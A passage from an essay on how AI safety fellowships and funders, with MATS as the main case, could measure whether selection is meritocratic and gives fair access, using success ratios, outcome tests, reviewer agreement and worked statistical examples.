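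This would still be an imperfect measure of favour. Judges may recognise a well-known post, or find it obvious because its ideas have since become common. Their ratings are also noisy, so some of the difference in quality will remain among posts with the same rating, as it did with the 80% accurate test. Having several judges rate each post would reduce that problem. Readers with limited time may also have good reason to choose an author whose earlier posts were useful. That is bad luck for an equally good newcomer, but it is different from favouring a friend.

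An experiment would give clearer results. Well-known writers could toss a coin to decide whether to publish each post under their own name or a new pseudonym. The average difference in readership would show how much the name adds, separately from the quality of the posts. But the experiment couldn't distinguish a reputation built on merit from one built on early luck.

### Two arguments that prove too much

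Testing whether prominent people in AI safety do good work requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on prominence. Citations and karma are unsuitable, because well-known people get more of both for the same work. People often argue that the field must be meritocratic because its prominent members do good work. That premise may well be true, but they need an independent measure to test it.

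The argument also assumes that good work led to prominence. But a prominent researcher can attract able collaborators and more funding, and will probably do better work as a result. The work supports the argument only if it was better than other people's before its author became well known.

Most importantly, the argument assumes that people who got less attention did worse work or had the same chance. In the invented field, with 1,000 people in each group, 180 succeed. Of these, 135 (75%) are highly skilled, compared with 45% of everyone who tried, so the successful people are unusually good. But 765 highly skilled people failed, while 45 less skilled people succeeded. If places were scarce, some skilled people would have to miss out, and that alone wouldn't be unfair. Evidence about the 180 alone can't show whether the skilled people who missed out had an equal chance.

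Critics make the opposite argument, that prominent people are privileged and so the field can't be meritocratic. Their premise is also hard to establish, because nobody has published figures on the family backgrounds of AI safety researchers. Even with such figures, one would need to compare prominent people with those who tried or could have tried to enter the field, not with the general public. In the invented field, two thirds of those who succeed have a long runway, compared with half of those who tried.

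The critics then have to assume that privilege helped people by some route other than merit. In the version of the invented field where selectors care only about true skill, 12% of people with long runway and 6% of the others succeed, so two thirds of the winners have long runway there too. We would therefore expect a privileged elite both from biased selection and from perfectly fair selection among people who had unequal chances to learn.

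A critic could reply that a field isn't meritocratic unless everyone had a fair chance to acquire merit. On that definition, the critic's argument holds if money built the skill, which a trial of randomly assigned stipends could test. A defender who means only that the best work wins can accept the trial's result and still call the field meritocratic. Neither argument justifies a conclusion about any particular person, because in the invented field a third of the people who succeed have short runway and a quarter aren't highly skilled.

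## Measures of fair access

A fellowship can find out whether its own applicants had a fair chance without knowing whether AI safety as a whole is a meritocracy. But it needs to choose a standard of fairness, because the same list of offers can meet one common standard and fail another.

### Four standards, one list of offers

Open competition is the least demanding standard of fair access. It requires employers to publicise jobs, accept applications from anyone and judge them on merit, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality of opportunity. A lottery meets this standard only if the candidates are equally qualified or there is no affordable way to tell them apart. Unwritten selection rules also make access less fair. MATS found its selection process was implicitly penalising AI-written text, and recommends an explicit policy partly because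 that would be fairer.

In the current entry, Gideon Elford explains why supporters of open competition can disagree about headhunting. A funder may seek out its grantees if the aim is only to put the best person in each post, but headhunting isn't enough if people should also have a fair chance to compete. This disagreement affects most of the money in AI safety, which goes to people a grantmaker already knows or seeks out.

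Fair access, in its basic sense, means that people of equal merit have equal chances. Measuring it means checking whether they actually succeed equally often, however open the process looks on paper.

The philosopher John Rawls went further, holding that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have "the same prospects of success regardless of their social class of origin". Elford illustrates the idea with Bernard Williams's story of a society that opens its warrior class to anyone strong enough, but where only the rich get in because everyone else is too badly fed to become strong. Stanford's *Fair Equality of Opportunity* notes the common objection that Rawls would correct for being born poor but not for being born with less talent.

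Proportional representation compares each group's share of places with its share of some population. Few people think every gap in representation is unjust, but the political theorist Anne Phillips defends equal outcomes between groups as a sign that individuals had equal opportunities.

Suppose a fellowship has 50 places and 300 applicants, and half of the country's people come from poorer families.

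| | Wealthier families | Poorer families |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| High native talent | 90 | 60 |
| Strong work so far (all of them highly talented) | 80 | 20 |
| Offers | 44 | 6 |

The fellowship advertises its 50 places widely, and its reviewers honestly apply the same criteria to everyone. But they are more likely to overlook strong work when they don't know the applicant's referee. How many of the places should have gone to people from poorer families?

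| Standard | Places for poorer families | Are six enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | No set number | Yes |
| Equal chances at equal merit | 10, because they did 20% of the strong work | No |
| Equal chances at equal native talent | 20, because they have 40% of the talent | No |
| Proportional representation | 25, or 17 if we compare with applicants | No |

The last three standards also conflict with each other. The fellowship could offer 20 places to people from poorer families by admitting all 20 strong applicants from that group, but then only 30 of the 80 strong applicants from wealthier families would get in. To offer 25 places to people from poorer families, it would have to admit five whose work isn't strong yet.

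The conflict between merit and native talent would disappear if help came earlier. If talented people from poorer families had produced strong work as often as the others (80 out of 90), about 53 of them would have done so. Equal chances at equal merit would then give them 20 places. Rawls's standard is therefore more useful for deciding who should get stipends and training than for judging a selection round. It is also hard to apply directly because, as Elford says, native talent isn't easy to measure.

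### Success ratios

The table lists six measures that a fellowship or funder could use.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success ratio | One group's success rate ÷ another's, at each stage | Group and last stage reached, for every applicant | MATS publishes overall rates by gender |
| Outcome test | Average later performance of those admitted from one group − the same for another group | Later ratings by group | Borrowed from research on lending and policing |
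| Reviewer agreement | Variance in quality ÷ total variance of single reviews | Two independent reviews of the same applications | Borrowed from peer review |
| Referee gains | Extra success with a referee, compared with extra later performance | Referees, decisions and later ratings | MATS has looked at both |
| Places without contacts | Places for people without prior contacts ÷ all places | Contacts before applying | MATS's data allow a rough version |
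| Success by runway | Success rate for each range of months | Runway at the deadline | No known use |

When selection has several stages, the ratio of one group's success rate to another's can be calculated for each stage, and multiplying these ratios gives the overall ratio. Suppose 30% of women and 40% of men pass stage 1, and 20% of each group then get a place. The ratios of women's to men's success rates are 0.75 and 1, so the overall ratio is 0.75 and the gap arises in stage 1. Equal success rates in stage 2 don't prove that stage 2 is fair. If stage 1 was too strict with women, the women who passed should be better than the men on average, and we would expect them to succeed more often in a fair stage 2.

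It also helps to report results by criterion, because someone who sees only the final ratio might blame the wrong part of the process. Yu and Su (2025), in *Evaluation Criteria and Women's Attainment of Elite STEM Education*, studied applications to Taiwan's most prestigious university. Male-dominated science and engineering departments rated women's written materials and interviews higher than men's. Women were still less likely to get in, because many departments also set their own tests, on which women did worse.

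A raw ratio can also mislead because the groups may differ in merit, but adjusting for merit can hide part of a disadvantage, as controlling for a mediator does. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) uses the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods to avoid lending to minorities. Comparing borrowers from the same neighbourhood would miss this discrimination. Similarly, comparing MATS applicants with equal stage 2 scores would miss any disadvantage that comes from the score itself.

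### Men and women at MATS

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives success rates by gender, counting applicants as successful if they got an offer or a place on the waiting list. In summer 2026, 76 of 918 men (8.3%) and 30 of 430 women (7.0%) succeeded, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.84. US federal guidelines on hiring from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so MATS would be just above that threshold.

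But the ratio is very uncertain. Statisticians usually calculate its interval on a logarithmic scale:

standard error = √(1/30 − 1/430 + 1/76 − 1/918) = 0.208

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the log ratio, so its limits are the ratio divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.208) = 1.50, or about 0.56 and 1.27. Women's true chances could be anywhere from just over half of men's to about a quarter higher.

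How many applicants would it take to detect a gap of this size, if it were real? Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real difference:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.083 × 0.917 + 0.070 × 0.930] ÷ (0.083 − 0.070)² ≈ 6,500

MATS has about twice as many men as women. At that ratio, detecting the gap reliably would take roughly 4,700 women and 9,900 men, or 11 rounds as large as the 2026 round. Data from the 2026 round alone would be enough to detect a gap reliably only if women passed at about half the rate of men. The calculation uses unrounded rates.

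| Cohort | Men who passed | Women who passed | Ratio | 95% interval | Applicants of known gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 of 377 (8.2%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 1.35 | 0.74–2.46 | 59% |
| 8 | 42 of 597 (7.0%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 0.75 | 0.40–1.40 | 58% |
| 9 | 45 of 484 (9.3%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 1.10 | 0.67–1.80 | 54% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 0.84 | 0.56–1.27 | 62% |

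Women passed more often than men in cohorts 7 and 9, and less often in the other two. MATS introduced central, partly blinded review in summer 2026. The ratio of women's chances of passing to men's was 1.04 across the three earlier cohorts combined. The 2026 ratio was 0.81 times as high, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.36, so central review may have halved women's relative chances, raised them by about a third, or had no effect.

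More data of the same kind wouldn't fully solve this. Cohort 9 already had some central review, so the change was gradual. MATS used an approximate definition of passing for cohorts 7 and 8. The applicants also changed: among those whose gender is known, the share of women rose from 24% to 31%. MATS says it can't separate the effects of its programme from changes in who applied. A fairer test would randomly assign half the applicants in one round to central review and send the other half straight to mentors.

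The missing answers could also account for the whole gap. Of the 189 people who passed in 2026, only 107 have a recorded gender. The other 82 came from about 830 applicants of unknown gender, a success rate of 9.9%, compared with 7.8% for applicants whose gender is recorded. If the unknown group has the same mix of men and women as the known one, we would expect about 26 of the 82 to be women. If 30 were women, men and women would have passed at the same rate.

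None of these numbers include people who never applied. MATS's table covers only completed applications, so it also leaves out anyone who opened the form and gave up, though they should be easy to count.

The Royal Society (2025), the UK's national academy of sciences, commissioned a profile of all the researchers in the UK who were eligible for its early-career fellowships and compared them with those who applied. The first comparison, published in 2021, found that applicants were less diverse in gender and ethnicity than the eligible pool. The Society then created a fellowship for researchers of Black heritage. AI safety has no agreed eligible pool because people enter from so many fields, but a fellowship's organisers could start by comparing applicants with one group they want to recruit from, such as machine-learning doctoral students.

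### When better performance misleads

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to detect a double standard without measuring everyone's merit beforehand. If the women a fellowship admits go on to do better than the men, it may have held the women to a higher standard.

This reasoning can fail when merit varies more in one group than in the other. Suppose a fellowship admits anyone with at least a 50% chance of doing good research, and 100 people apply from each of two countries. Half the applicants from the first country have a 60% chance and half have 40%. Half the applicants from the second have a 90% chance and half have 10%. The fellowship admits 50 people from each country, and 60% of those admitted from the first and 90% of those admitted from the second do good research. By the outcome test, applicants from the second country would seem to have faced a higher bar, although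 the bar was the same for everyone.

The test goes wrong because it measures the average person admitted, while a double standard affects people near the cutoff. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem can distort real results. MATS compared people nearer the cutoff when it measured applicants admitted for high coding scores against the lowest scorers admitted normally. It could compare men and women near the cutoff in the same way, but each group would include only a handful of people.

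Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the outcome test with success rates. They conclude that a group faced a higher bar only when a smaller share of its members got in and those who did performed better. In the example, equal shares of both groups got in, so the combined test would correctly show no evidence of a double standard.

Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California. Discrimination here means searching people on weaker evidence. The combined test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies. In about a third of agencies, the ordinary outcome test suggested that police searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people, which they regard as implausible given other research.

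The combined test is reliable if one group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as estimated merit rises. It can fail when one group has more people at both extremes. In Gaebler and Goel's illustration, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 38% of one group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 50% of the other group, of whom 62% repay. The combined test would wrongly find discrimination against the first group.

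This is a particular problem when comparing people with and without contacts. Suppose 30 out of 100 people in each group would do good research. Mentors know the people with contacts well, so they give 25 of them a 90% chance of doing good research and the other 75 a 10% chance. They can't tell the strangers apart, so they give each a 30% chance. If the bar is 50%, the fellowship admits 25 people with contacts and no strangers. It applies the same bar to both groups, but equally good strangers have no chance of getting in. Nobody can run an outcome test, because no strangers were admitted. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, a 2023 study of prediction in health care and elsewhere, describes the same pattern, in which groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme estimates and are likely to lose out when only the highest scores count.

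Fellowships are also small. If all 30 women and 76 men who passed at MATS had become fellows, the programme could reliably detect only a gap in ratings of at least about 0.6 standard deviations. The result might depend on whose ratings it used, too. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts between mentors' ratings and separate reviews of the fellows, so different groups could easily score higher on the two measures.

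### Agreement between reviewers

Reviewer agreement doesn't require any information about applicants' backgrounds. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, start with the reliability of a single review:

reliability = variance in quality ÷ (variance in quality + variance in error)

If reviewers are independent and equally strict, this equals the correlation between two reviews of the same applications. The average of several reviews is more reliable:

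reliability of n reviews = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that reviewers' scores for grant proposals often correlate at only 0.2–0.4. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 and MATS's acceptance rate of 5.7%. It uses the same bell-curve calculation as the earlier estimate of how many of the best applicants get in.

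| Independent reviews | Reliability of the average | Correlation with quality | Share of the best 5.7% who get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 54% |

These shares are upper limits, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Adding reviewers seems to work better than training them. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reports that training has little or no effect on review quality.

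A programme should measure agreement among reviewers on a random sample of all applications. One study found no agreement among reviewers of top-quality grant proposals. In response, *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that such a result doesn't rule out agreement across the full range of proposals, partly because the best ones differ so little.

MATS has published a similar measure, the correlation between its central score and each stream's ranking of its applicants. Across 25 streams, MATS found correlations from −0.60 to 0.88 and concluded that streams vary substantially. But 21 of the streams had ranked ten people or fewer. If every stream had the same weak underlying correlation with the score, chance alone would give the measured correlations a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the actual figure is 0.42. These data therefore give almost no reason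 to think that some streams follow the score more closely than others.

### Contacts and runway

To compare referee gains, a programme would take applicants with similar scores and measure how much more often those with a referee from the field are accepted, and how much better they later perform. A large gain in acceptance with no gain in performance suggests that selectors overvalue such referees. MATS looked at both gains, but in different cohorts and with too few fellows to draw a conclusion. The comparison shares the outcome test's weakness, because good information about an applicant widens the spread of estimated merit.

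The share of places that go to people without contacts is easier to calculate. At MATS in 2026, 74% of the people whom mentors ranked had no referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 89% of applicants. Referees are only a rough sign of contacts, because someone whose friend in the field read their application may list two professors as referees. A programme could also raise the share by turning down good people with contacts, so it should check that the quality of fellows' work doesn't fall.

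Comparing success rates by runway would show whether people with savings get in more often. A programme should ask how much runway applicants have at the deadline, because people use up their savings while they keep trying. It should count people as well as applications. In the earlier example, the success ratio per application was 1, but people who could afford eight attempts were 2.3 times as likely to get in eventually as those who could afford three. Several fellowships would have to share records to measure this properly, since rejected applicants often try elsewhere.

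If people who can go longer without income succeed more often, that wouldn't show that selectors favour people with money, because savings can also give people time to do better work.

### Criteria that conflict

Even with perfect records, a fellowship may be unable to meet every reasonable standard at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions for a score that estimates each person's chance of something, such as doing good research:

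- A score should mean the same in every group. If people score 80%, then 80% of them should do good research, whichever group they belong to.
- People who would do good research should have the same average score in every group.
- People who wouldn't should also have the same average score in every group.

A score that predicts who would do good research can be held to three conditions of fairness between groups. It should give accurate probabilities within each group, people who would do good research should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who would not. "Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that no score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of people who would do good research. A score can come close to meeting all three only when one of these exceptions is nearly true.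 The proof applies to human judgement as well as to algorithms.

An invented example with 100 people in each group shows why.

| | Long runway | Short runway |
|---|---|---|
| Score 80% | 50 people, 40 of them good | 20 people, 16 of them good |
| Score 20% | 50 people, 10 of them good | 80 people, 16 of them good |
| Good researchers in all | 50 | 32 |
| Average score of good researchers | 68% | 50% |
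| Good researchers who get in if the bar is 50% | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The score is accurate for both groups, and the fellowship treats everyone with the same score alike. But a good researcher with short runway is much less likely to get in than one in the other group, who has an 80% chance. To match that, the fellowship would have to admit 48 of the 80 low scorers with short runway, and only about ten of the 48 would do good research.

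The definition of fair access therefore doesn't settle what counts as merit. This fellowship gives people of equal merit equal chances if merit means a selector's best estimate of their expected contribution, but not if it means the quality of the work they would actually do. Better tests would reduce the conflict between these two meanings. Paying people with short financial runway while they build skills would also reduce it, because the groups would become more alike before anyone scored them.

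### Privacy, gaming and applicants' time

Publishing figures by stage for small groups could reveal how far a particular applicant got. In 2026, for example, MATS had 25 non-binary applicants, one of whom passed. Leaving out that one number wouldn't help if MATS published the total and the figures for men and women, because anyone could subtract the 76 men and 30 women from the 107 people who passed. It is safer to combine several rounds or merge small groups. Programmes should also store applicants' demographic answers separately from their names and keep them from reviewers.

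Combining rounds also makes the estimates more precise. A programme that compares 20 groups in every round should expect about one false alarm each time, even if it treats everyone equally, so it should decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

Setting a target for the success ratio can make access worse. Suppose MATS had persuaded another 100 women to apply in 2026, most of them beginners, and two had passed. Two more women would have succeeded, but the success ratio would have dropped from 0.84 to 0.73. A programme that wanted a better ratio could stop encouraging women to apply. Publishing the number of applicants and successes next to the ratio makes this easier to spot.

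Applicants may also change their answers if they think it will help them get selected. If a fellowship gives preference to people with little savings, some applicants will understate theirs. The fellowship will get more honest answers if it asks after applicants submit the form and promises not to use the answers in selection.

Every question takes time, although not much compared with the rest of an application. Two minutes from each of 2,200 people adds up to 73 hours. MATS could save more time than that by dropping one of the two parts of its research-taste test, which it is considering. Scores on the two parts had a correlation of about 0.64.

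### A minimal data set

Other selective programmes already publish results by stage. Marshall Scholarships' *Application Demographics Report* (2026) covers 1,023 applicants for postgraduate study in Britain and shows how many from each US region reached each stage. The National School of Healthcare Science's *Gender of direct entry applicants at each stage of STP recruitment* breaks down applicants by gender at the four stages of recruitment to a British training programme for scientists.

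An AI safety fellowship or funder could start with the following:

| Record | How to collect it | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, ethnicity, country and parents' education | Optional form after submission | Numbers at each stage, including people who didn't answer |
| Earlier applications and how far they got | The programme's own records | Success per person and per application |
| Contacts with mentors or staff, and any help from people in the field | The same optional form | Share of applicants and of places without contacts |
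| Runway: under 3 months, 3–6, 6–12 or over 12 | The same optional form | Success rate in each range |
| A second independent review | A random tenth of all applications | Agreement between the two reviews |
| Quality of later work | Judges who don't know the authors rate one piece each from fellows and near misses | Averages and spread by group, over several rounds |
| Hours spent applying | Short survey of a random sample | Median hours by stage reached |

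For a programme the size of MATS, a tenth of applications is about 220, enough to estimate a correlation of 0.3 to within about 0.12. If each review takes 20 minutes, the second reviews would take about 73 hours of reviewers' time and none of the applicants'. A funder with 50 applications a year could have all of them reviewed twice, but it should combine several years' figures before comparing groups.
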